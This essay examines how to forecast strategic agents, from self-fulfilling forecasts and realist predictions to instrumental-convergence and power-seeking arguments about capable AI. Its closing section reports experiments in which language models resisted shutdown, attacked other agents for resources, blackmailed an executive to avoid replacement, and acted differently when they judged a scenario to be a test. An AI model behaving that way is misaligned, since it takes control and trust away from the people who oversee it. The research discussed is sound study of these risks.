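A stable forecast can have a larger error than an unstable one. At the stable forecast of 20%, the average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If the lender predicted no defaults, interest would be lower and only 10% of borrowers would default, so the error would be 0.10. The forecast of no defaults is wrong about the probability but scores better because it makes the borrowers' behaviour less uncertain. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may therefore have a reason to steer people towards predictable behaviour, even with a forecast it knows to be false.

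Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, discuss this problem for an AI system whose forecasts can influence the events they predict. Such a system might be rewarded using a *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, under which honest probabilities score best if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If it does, honest probabilities may no longer score best. A stop-gradient makes training ignore the forecast's influence on the outcome. Like the lender's retraining, this favours forecasts that come true once people have reacted to them.

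More than one forecast may come true if people believe it. For example, depositors who believe a forecast of a bank run will withdraw their money and cause one, while depositors who believe a forecast of no run will leave their money in the bank. Both forecasts would be perfectly accurate, so training a system only for accuracy would not favour the one that keeps the bank open.

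## Forecasting states from their position and interests

Forecasters aren't given a government's payoffs, and a government often has far more options than a goalkeeper or someone playing matching pennies. Some political scientists forecast a government's behaviour from how powerful its state is compared with others. Others ask experts what each person or group involved in a decision wants, and then calculate where the bargaining will end.

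### Pressure to balance

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the founding work of *structural realism*, which explains what states do mainly by their position among other states. Like Satz and Ferejohn's account of constrained choice, it leaves out the psychology of the people who decide. The argument has four steps:

1. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after its own security.
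2. States that neglect their security suffer for it, and the others learn to imitate those that do well.
3. All states have to perform much the same tasks, so the main difference between them is how much power they have.
4. A state that becomes much stronger than the rest is a danger to them, so they tend to *balance* against it by arming themselves or forming alliances.

Suppose three states have strengths of 5, 4 and 3. If the weakest joins the strongest, they can easily defeat the middle one, but the weakest is then alone with a partner that could turn on it. If it joins the middle state, their combined strength of 7 holds off the strongest and both survive. Waltz therefore expected states to join the weaker side when they were free to choose.

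### Forecasts after the Cold War

The collapse of Soviet power changed the structure of world politics within about two years, and several realists forecast what would follow. John Mearsheimer argued in "Back to the Future" (1990) that Europe would become much more prone to war if both superpowers withdrew their forces from it. In "The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent" (1993), he wrote that Ukraine was unlikely to hand its nuclear weapons to Russia, the state it feared most.

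In "The Emerging Structure of International Politics" (1993), Waltz expected Germany and Japan to find it hard to keep refusing the role of a great power, including nuclear weapons. He also thought NATO had only years left because it had lost its opponent. In "The Unipolar Illusion" (1993), Christopher Layne predicted that American dominance would end some time between 2000 and 2010.

In "Structural Realism after the Cold War" (2000), Waltz forecast that other states would balance against the United States but said that structural realism could not predict when. Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) forecast that China, if it kept growing, would try to dominate Asia, and that the United States and China's neighbours would try to stop it.

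| Forecast | How it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Mearsheimer, 1990:** more war in Europe if both superpowers leave | Untested, because American forces stayed. There have been wars in Yugoslavia and Ukraine, but none between the western European powers. |
| **Mearsheimer, 1993:** Ukraine keeps its nuclear weapons | Wrong. The last warheads went to Russia in 1996. |
| **Waltz, 1993:** strong pressure on Germany and Japan to acquire nuclear weapons | Neither has done so in 33 years. |
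| **Waltz, 1993:** NATO fades away | Wrong so far. It has grown from 16 members to 32. |
| **Layne, 1993:** American dominance ends by 2010 | Too early. The United States still accounted for over 40% of the world's military spending in 2010. |
| **Waltz, 2000:** other states balance against the United States | Partly right. China and Russia have drawn closer, but most rich democracies are still American allies. |
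| **Mearsheimer, 2001:** the United States and China's neighbours resist a rising China | Largely right so far. |

The forecasts were less accurate about particular decisions, such as whether to keep a weapon or an alliance, than about which powers would become rivals. Mearsheimer misjudged what Ukraine would do, but he had warned that a Ukraine without nuclear weapons would have no reliable way to deter a Russian attack. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

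In 1993, Waltz doubted that Germany and Japan would be content for long with the protection the United States was already giving them. A realist could say that they didn't need nuclear weapons because this protection continued, but Waltz's doubt weakens that defence.

### Pressures and policies

Waltz defended his theory more generally by arguing that it explains the pressures on states, not the policy a particular government adopts in response. He compared it to the theory of gravity, which nobody expects to explain the path of a falling leaf.

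This is a reasonable limit for a theory, but it gives a forecaster little to use. If a state that balances confirms the theory, and one that doesn't is said to have resisted the pressure, the theory allows every outcome and scores zero on Selten's measure. The political scientist John Vasquez complained in 1997 that realists kept revising their account of balancing to fit cases that contradicted it. Waltz's forecast from 2000 has a similar weakness, because it gives no date and so can never be proved wrong.

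A theory of pressures could still forecast an aggregate pattern, such as how often states balance, and researchers could check the forecast against many cases, but a biased choice of cases would undermine the test. Bueno de Mesquita (2011) argues in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* that well-known claims about how the balance of power affects stability rest on such a choice. He gives the example of alliances. Attackers avoid states whose allies seem likely to fight, so looking only at states that were attacked makes alliances look almost worthless. By some estimates, allies fail to help in as many as 70% of those cases.

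Suppose there are 100 alliances, and in 80 of them the ally would fight. Potential attackers judge each ally correctly nine times out of ten, and attack whenever they expect the ally to stay out. They therefore attack 8 states with reliable allies and 18 with unreliable ones. A historian who studied those 26 attacks would find that the ally stayed out in 69% of them, even though 80% of all allies would have fought.

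### A model of political bargaining

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has spent decades forecasting particular decisions with a model of his own. No single publication sets it out in full, so Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011), in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, pieced together the version he used before 2009 from his books and articles. It works roughly as follows:

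1. The forecaster describes the decision as a scale, such as the number of years before a new rule takes effect.
2. Experts list everyone who will try to influence the decision. They give each of these actors a position on the scale, a number for its influence, and a number for its *salience*, which is how much it cares about this issue.
3. The model multiplies each actor's influence by its salience to get a weight. It then finds the *weighted median*, which is the position with no more than half of the total weight on either side of it.
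4. For every pair of actors, the model estimates what each would expect to gain or lose by challenging the other to change position. This depends on how much support each would get from everyone else, and on how willing each is to take risks.
5. If both expect to gain, they come into conflict. If both expect to lose, neither moves. If only one expects to gain, the other moves part or all of the way towards it.
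6. Each actor accepts one of the proposals it has received, preferring to move as little as it can. The model recalculates the median from the new positions and begins another round.

One of Bueno de Mesquita's examples is a dispute in the European Community over how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Germany wanted a delay of four years. Its influence of 0.16 multiplied by its salience of 80 gives it a weight of 12.8. The table adds up the weights of the countries at each position.

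| Delay wanted | Countries | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| **4 years** | Germany, Netherlands, Denmark, Luxembourg | 24.8 |
| **7 years** | Greece, Belgium, Ireland | 9.3 |
| **10 years** | Britain, France, Italy | 33.6 |

The total is 67.7, so half is 33.85. The countries that wanted four years don't reach half by themselves, but together with those that wanted seven they have 34.1, so the weighted median is seven years. The margin is narrow. If the experts had put Greece's salience at 60 instead of 70, the first two groups would have had 33.3 and the median would have been ten years.

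The rounds of bargaining then change the forecast. If Germany challenges France, the countries at four years support Germany and those at ten support France, while those at seven are equally far from both. Germany's chance of winning is therefore

24.8 / (24.8 + 33.6) = 42%.

Suppose France expects a gain of 0.4 from the dispute, and Germany expects a loss of 0.1. In Scholz and colleagues' reading, Germany then moves a quarter (0.1/0.4) of the way towards France's position, from 4 years to 5.5.

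Bueno de Mesquita published a forecast of 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the governments were willing to negotiate for longer. The actual delay was 8.83 years. Both forecasts were much closer than the weighted median of seven years, so the bargaining rounds seem to have improved the prediction in this case, although publishing two figures also gave him two chances to be close.

### The record at the CIA

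The best-known evidence for the model comes from Stanley Feder, a former analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency. According to Bueno de Mesquita, Feder tested it more than 1,200 times at the agency and found it accurate 90% of the time. The questions included who would replace Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, what the Philippines would do about American military bases, and whether the Soviet coup would succeed.

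The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts who supplied the model's inputs did equally well. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita explains that Feder's 1995 study used two standards. A forecast was "on target" if it was close to the actual outcome, and both the model and the experts achieved this about 90% of the time. A forecast hit the "bull's eye" if it was exactly right, which the model achieved about 60% of the time and the experts half as often. When the model and the experts disagreed in the cases Feder examined, the model was right.

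The evidence for the model is therefore mainly that its forecasts are more precise. In an interview quoted in *The New Nostradamus*, Feder said that the agency's ordinary analyses were vague by comparison, even when they were right. Precision helps anyone who has to act on a forecast. But the bull's-eye comparison may partly reflect how the two sides expressed themselves, because an analyst who writes that a government will probably offer some concessions can't hit a bull's eye, however well they understand the situation. Outsiders can't repeat the test, since the CIA has released some of the questions but not the dates when it asked them.

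Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing experts' political forecasts, also objected that a 90% hit rate can't be judged without knowing how hard the questions were. It would be no achievement for someone forecasting that it won't rain in Phoenix. He added that beating individual experts isn't difficult, because averaging their opinions usually does so.

Bueno de Mesquita replied that the questions were difficult and controversial, and that he and others had published hundreds of forecasts in academic journals and books before the outcomes were known. He also compared his newer model with a forecast of no change, using each to predict from 1980 data how democratic about 100 countries would be in every year up to 2008. The no-change forecast was more accurate during the 1980s, and the model after about 1990.

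However, nobody made those forecasts in 1980. The model used no later data, but when its designer chose how to measure the inputs and decided that one round of bargaining would stand for one year, he already knew that democracy had spread after the Cold War. A forecast published in advance is better evidence. Bueno de Mesquita's 2009 book predicted that the Copenhagen climate summit that December would fail, and it did, though one correct prediction proves little.

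Comparisons with rival models have given mixed results. Bueno de Mesquita reports that his model did better than others on European decisions in 1994, but worse in a larger test in 2006. One of the most accurate models in the 2006 test simply averaged the actors' positions, weighted by their influence and salience, although for the car standards this gives 7.4 years, which is further from the actual outcome than his forecast. His newer model outperformed its competitors in most of the tests in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), and he acknowledged that another new model might do better still.

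### Inputs and missing details

The model depends on experts to say which actors matter, what they want and how much they care. Forecasters usually find these premises about payoffs the hardest to establish, and the experts supply them before the model calculates anything. A forecaster who knew only what each government was able to do could not use the model. Scholz and colleagues add that Bueno de Mesquita has not described in the open literature how he collects the experts' judgements.

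The computer code was also unpublished. Bueno de Mesquita said in a newspaper interview that his former firm owned it, but that he had published enough of the mathematics for others to build something close. Scholz and colleagues found this only partly true. For the dispute over cars, their reconstruction matched his published diagrams of which countries expected to gain from challenging which others, except for one diagram that they thought he had mislabelled.

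The final forecast was harder to reproduce. After the first round, the replication's median was 8.4 years, close to the original 8.35. It then rose to 9.9, stayed there for three more rounds, fell to 7.4 and climbed again to 9.6 by the eighth round. The replicators saw no reason why the procedure should ever settle, so the forecast depends on when the forecaster stops it.

The results also depended on a setting for how likely an actor is to keep its position if nobody challenges it. Bueno de Mesquita had used both 0.5 and 1 in different publications, and switching between them changed whether some countries expected to gain or lose from a dispute. When Scholz and colleagues tried another of his examples, from 1997, neither setting produced results close to his. Their version may differ from his, but without his code, nobody outside his firm could tell whether the original had the same problems.

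### Acting out the conflict

When the New Zealand government split up its electricity generator in the late 1990s, the managers of one of the resulting companies tried to predict how their new competitors would behave by role-playing those competitors' managers. The behaviour in these sessions was so different from what they expected that they ignored it. They also tried game theory, which one manager called "no help at all". They later learned, to their detriment, that the role-playing had been accurate.

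Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested whether this was more than a good story. He used descriptions of six real conflicts, most of them disguised or obscure enough that participants were unlikely to recognise them:

- *Artists' Protest:* artists wanted financial support from their government.
- *Distribution Channel:* a manufacturer proposed a commercial partnership.
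- *55% Pay Plan:* American football players wanted a share of the owners' revenue.
- *Zenith Investment:* a steel company's managers disagreed about buying new plants.
- *Panalba Drug Policy:* a company's board decided what to do about a harmful drug.
- *Nurses Dispute:* nurses went on strike over pay.

Forecasters using each method chose from the same list of possible decisions. Twenty-one game theorists made 99 forecasts, and 290 people, mostly students, made 207 using only their own judgement. Another 933 people acted out the conflicts in groups. Each person received a role, read the description and negotiated in character, usually for less than an hour. Each group's decision counted as one forecast, for a total of 158. Some of the data on role-playing and unaided judgement came from earlier studies by J. Scott Armstrong.

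The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts. The first column is the chance of picking the right decision at random.

| | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Artists' Protest** | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| **Distribution Channel** | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| **55% Pay Plan** | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| **Zenith Investment** | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| **Panalba Drug Policy** | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
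| **Nurses Dispute** | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The game theorists' advantage over unaided judgement came entirely from the drug case. *Role Play Works* points out that on the other five conflicts they were right 28% of the time, compared with 27% for the unaided judges. The drug case was also the only one in which the opposing sides never met. The board did what was best for the company and the consumers had no chance to respond, so there was little strategic interaction to analyse.

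Only the artists' protest involved a government as a party, and every method was least accurate on that case. These results are therefore better evidence about companies and unions than about states.

### Whether the game theorists had a fair test

Green wrote to 558 game theorists and other members of their professional networks. Most of those who declined said they were too busy, while six thought it inappropriate to apply game theory to these problems and four said they didn't have enough information. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting decisions in individual real conflicts is "not what game theory is good at".

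The forecasters who took part had a median of just over six years' experience and spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Neither more experience nor more time clearly improved their accuracy. Those with over ten years' experience were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for those with less than five.

It is less clear that they used game theory. Green asked them how they had reached each forecast, and had five economics students rate the answers from 0 to 10 for evidence of its use. The average rating was 2.2. The students also rated the answers for knowledge of game theory. Forecasts rated at least 3 for knowledge were right 48% of the time and the others 33%, but there were so few forecasts that this difference could easily be due to chance.

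Armstrong's commentary, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, argues that the design favoured the game theorists and that their advantage over unaided judgement may be illusory. Armstrong was not a neutral judge, since he had supplied much of the data, but a larger study, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), supported him. It used eight conflicts, including five from earlier research. Game theorists were right in 31% of 102 forecasts, students using their own judgement in 32% of 357, and role-playing groups in 62% of 105.

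These experiments seem a fair test of asking a game theorist for an opinion, as a manager with a dispute might. They aren't a good test of a formal model, because the descriptions gave no payoffs and the game theorists had no experts to question about what each side wanted. Nobody compared role-playing with Bueno de Mesquita's model on the same conflicts, so we can't tell from the CIA's 90% and Green's 64% which method is better.

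Role-playing also starts from each side's position, interests and options, but nobody has to turn them into numbers or work out what the parties believe about each other, because the players form those beliefs as they negotiate. The players don't seem to need much expertise, since most of Green's players were students. However, a single run is unreliable. In the steel case, 10 of the 17 groups reached the real decision, so a forecaster would need to run several groups and see which decision was most common.

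Language models could make those repeated runs much cheaper. Payne's simulated nuclear crises can't show how accurate such runs would be, because the crises were invented, so there was no real decision to compare with the models' choices. To test models the way Green tested students, a researcher would need real conflicts that ended after the models' training data was collected. Otherwise a model might remember what the government did.

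## Whether greater capability makes an agent easier to predict

Students could act out the nurses' dispute because they thought much like the real nurses and managers. A forecaster facing a far more capable agent has nobody who can play its part. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a forecaster who knows such an agent's goal can still predict the result, but not the actions that bring it about. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a forecaster can predict some of the actions without knowing the goal, because the same actions help with almost any goal.

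### Predicting the win but not the moves

The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a human with greatly amplified intelligence, but the magazine editor John Campbell turned the story down, telling him that nobody could write it. Vinge came to believe that once such minds exist, the world "will pass beyond our understanding". *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI, rejects the idea that we can know nothing about them, but agrees that we usually can't predict exactly what they will do. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If its programmers could have predicted its every move, they could have played just as well themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's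 help.

Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans. "Consistently" matters because the chess argument shows only that a weaker player can't predict every move, and they might still predict many. Deep Blue's programmers could also, in principle, have predicted its moves by running a second copy of the program. Lewis and Richardson similarly argued that the predictability of Scriven's avoider depended on how much computing the predictor had.

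In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) says he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, but he can predict the result of Kasparov's game. Although he can't say which of countless final positions will occur, he gives most of the probability to those in which Kasparov has won.

A forecaster can assign the same probabilities to two programs' next moves and still expect different results. Arbital describes a hypothetical program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that the forecaster gave to Deep Blue's moves. The forecaster expects to lose to Deep Blue but beat RandomBlue.

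A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a building has ten rooms in a row. Each has four doors, only one of which leads to the next room or, from the last room, outside. An expert knows the right doors, and the forecaster doesn't. The forecaster therefore gives each door a 25% chance, both for the expert and for a visitor who picks at random. But the expert is certain to get out, while the visitor's chance of picking correctly every time is

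(1/4)¹⁰,

or about one in a million. The forecaster knows that the expert's choice will match the right door, wherever that is, and the probabilities for the separate doors leave this out. In chess, the right move isn't secret, since it follows from the rules, but the forecaster can't do enough calculation to find it.

If Deep Blue makes a move that the forecaster thought unlikely, the move probably has an advantage that the forecaster missed, whereas a similarly surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

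Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that predictable results don't require intelligence. One pointed out that a pinball always ends up in the hole. Another replied that a forecaster who knows the probabilities of each bounce can work out where the ball will end up, but can't work out who will win a chess game from their probabilities for Kasparov's moves. A third reader gave an example that is harder to dismiss: a thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room at 20°C, although nobody can say when the heating will come on. The result seems to be predictable because the system keeps correcting deviations from a target. A more capable system can then correct for larger disturbances, as a more powerful heater can keep a room warm in a colder winter.

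### When skill makes a move easier to predict

Better players can be easier to predict in a forced position. If a forecaster sees that White can checkmate in one move, they can expect Kasparov to play it, while a beginner might miss it. The quantal response formula gives the same pattern. If the best of two options is worth 1 more than the other, a player with a sensitivity *λ* of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 5 picks it 99% of the time.

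Skill makes a player easier to predict here only because the forecaster can also find the best move. Arbital accepts that a simple, closed game may have a best line of play that we already know, so no player can surprise us by playing better. With a chess program, a forecaster can find strong moves in harder positions too. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues reported in 2020 that stronger amateurs chose the move preferred by the program Stockfish more often than weaker ones did. A spectator may therefore find better players easier to predict with such a program, but finds them harder to predict without one.

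When good play requires randomising, skill can make an agent's moves harder to predict, even for a forecaster who has solved the game. Skill doesn't necessarily make the result predictable either. In matching pennies, for example, it gives no advantage against an opponent who chooses by tossing a fair coin.

Predicting the winner also depends on the gap between the players, rather than on how good either of them is. Under the Elo system of chess ratings, a player who is rated *d* points above the opponent has an expected score of

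1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. But if both players improve by 400 points, the forecast stays exactly the same. Armies or firms that all become more capable together may therefore be no easier to predict than before.

### When the goal is unknown

Yudkowsky also gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. That prediction requires him to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

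A forecaster can't predict where a skilled driver will end up without a belief about where the driver wants to go. If a taxi driver is equally likely to be heading for any of five places, the forecaster can give each place only a 20% chance, however good the driver is. Even a forecast that Kasparov will win at chess can fail for this reason, since he might let a nervous child beat him.

Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goal from what its earlier actions achieved. This works well for Kasparov, who left a long record of games he was clearly trying to win, but less well for a new agent or one with a reason to hide its goal.

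The forecaster can still predict that the driver will probably stop for petrol if the taxi's tank is nearly empty, because refuelling would help the driver reach any of the five destinations.

### Means that serve many goals

Omohundro made this argument about AI systems in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Bostrom developed it in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some means would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. His examples include staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. More computers would help both an agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make paperclips, and neither could do much toward its goal after being switched off.

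Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates two claims: that certain means would help with many goals, and that agents will pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To predict whether an agent will take an option that helps with one of its goals, a forecaster also has to know how the agent ranks the whole outcome.

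He adds that an argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people want some money and influence, but very few try to take over the world, and not only because they expect to fail.

### Counting the goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to formalise the thesis. In a simple example, an agent chooses between two branches. One leads to a single final state, such as shutdown, and the other lets the agent choose among three. The forecaster doesn't know how much the agent values any of the four states, and treats the values as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to be the one the agent values most, so the probability that this state lies on the larger branch is three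 in four.

The theorem covers more complicated cases, which the researchers model as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A *reward* is a number assigned to each state. A *policy* assigns an action to every state, and an *optimal* policy yields the highest total reward when later rewards are discounted by a factor of *γ* per step.

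Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

power(*s*) = [(1 − *γ*)/*γ*] × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get from state *s*, and E is the average over possible rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front converts the total to the scale of a single reward. If rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a final state has a power of 1/2. The state where the agent chooses among three final states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

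The theorem doesn't need independent draws. Any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 orders, and the largest value lands on the larger branch in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger branch as the smaller one, whatever the values are. The larger branch has to contain a copy of the smaller, meaning that relabelling the states turns every future on the smaller branch into one on the larger. A related result covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For any given final state, including shutdown, most rearrangements make it at least as good for these agents to end up somewhere else.

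Turner and colleagues prove their results only for finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and for agents that choose perfectly. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward rather than an arbitrary one.

### What the count depends on

The result at the fork changes if some of the final states are alike. If the agent values all three states on the larger branch equally, the best state is on that branch only half the time, although the number of states hasn't changed.

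Thorstad uses a similar point against the theorem. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in 97 states in Dreamland and three elsewhere, counting states would imply that the best one is in Dreamland 97% of the time. If this were a sound forecast, engineers could make an agent safe by adding enough harmless states. If a sophisticated agent would instead see all these states as much the same, the number of states would also be weak evidence of how it would treat shutdown.

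This seems a strong objection to using the count as a forecast, because the count depends on how finely somebody divides the world into states. Selten's measure has the same weakness, since adding irrelevant options to a list can make a forecast look better. The objection is weaker against the informal argument, which relies on the fact that most projects need somebody to continue them.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the assumption that agents choose perfectly. In its Pac-Man example, the player can go left and die, or go right and eat either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the player values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0. Swapping death's value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. For every set of values that favours death, there are therefore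 two that favour a fruit.

They call a decision rule *retargetable* if rearranging its settings can redirect it from the smaller group of outcomes to the larger. If *n* rearrangements always do this, and never produce the same settings twice, at least *n* times as many settings favour the larger group as the smaller. The rule doesn't have to maximise anything. For example, a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1 is retargetable, but one that always chooses death isn't.

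An agent that picks a final state at random also satisfies the condition. At the fork, it takes the larger branch three times in four, as often as a perfect maximiser whose values we don't know. The prediction therefore doesn't depend on the agent being capable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate about a different connection, that more powerful training methods may let designers direct an agent towards more kinds of outcome, which would make the process that produces agents more retargetable.

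### From possible goals to trained agents

Even if most possible goals favour staying in operation, training doesn't select a goal at random. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that an agent trained with a reward may not end up pursuing that reward. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, goes much further and describes the thousands of hours he spent on the power-seeking theorems as misdirected. His main target is another counting argument, that training will probably produce a model that hides its aims because more goals are compatible with hiding them than with honesty. But he also includes his own two papers among the counting arguments he considers irrelevant.

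One of Turner's examples is a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the network was trained on only 992. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gives wrong answers nearly everywhere else. If training picked such functions at random, the network would have learned nothing useful, yet it added new pairs correctly. Turner concludes that counting possibilities does not show what training will produce. He still worries that people will deliberately build autonomous systems and give them large projects, or misuse them.

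Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to extend the theorem to account for training. They assumed that an agent learns one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training, and proved under simplifying assumptions that it will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their assumption about learning narrows the set of possible goals, but a forecaster still has to estimate how likely training is to produce each remaining goal. The addition example suggests that training can strongly favour some of them.

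Thorstad uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour a crime. The existence of these rearrangements doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He expects training to give highly capable AI systems similar protection against harmful choices, and notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused when he asked if it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure sooner. That is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does.

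In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. He finds that such an agent would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires and having more choices later.

The bias against chance may be the least obvious. Suppose an agent can have A for certain, B for certain, or an even gamble between C and D, and its values for all four are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The gamble's value is the average of C's and D's, so it is less likely to be very high than the value of A or B. The gamble is the best option 29% of the time, and A and B are each best 35% of the time. A forecaster who used this bias to predict a single option, A or B, would still be wrong about 65% of the time.

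Gallow thinks such biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. Even the preference for more choices needn't lead an agent to disempower people, because a world with fewer agents to deal with may offer fewer options.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes one of the means that Gallow accepted, which is keeping the same goals. Suppose a machine that collects stamps changes its goal to collecting coins. The paper argues that the machine is never irrational, because it does what its goal requires before the change and no longer has that goal afterwards. This may be right about rationality, but a forecaster wants to know what the machine will do. If it chooses by estimating how many stamps each option will bring, it will refuse the change, because becoming a coin collector would bring fewer stamps.

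### Tests on AI models

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research tested whether thirteen language models would resist shutdown. Each model worked through simple maths problems on a computer, and learned partway through that the computer would shut down if the model asked for another problem. The model could prevent this by interfering with the shutdown mechanism. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, one model did so in up to 97% of runs, while others hardly ever did.

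Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the test in 2025. They argued that the models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and were mostly trying to finish the problems. When they told the models that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting.

This is good evidence against a drive to survive at any cost. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which predicts that an agent will resist shutdown so that it can finish its task. The results still count against forecasting from options alone, because the models had the same opportunity to interfere but their behaviour varied greatly with the wording of the instructions. It also varied among leading models of similar general ability, so capability wasn't enough to predict it.

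In 2025, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami tested language models for resource-seeking in a simulated world where the models had to find energy or die. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked other agents for resources at rates above 80%. When the task required crossing a deadly zone to fetch treasure, compliance fell from 100% to 33%. Masumori and Ikegami concluded that training on text had given the models habits that favour survival. The models may also have been behaving like characters in games and stories, and the experiment can't easily distinguish this from reasoning about what would help with a goal.

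Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (2025) gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers deliberately closed off most other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates don't show how often a model would choose blackmail in an ordinary office. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was a test. A forecast based only on the runs it called a test would have badly underestimated how often it blackmailed when it called the situation real.

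All these experiments measure choices within a setting the researchers designed, and a more capable agent is more likely to find an option they left out. In August 2026, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents under evaluation the previous month had acted outside the setting their designers had assumed.
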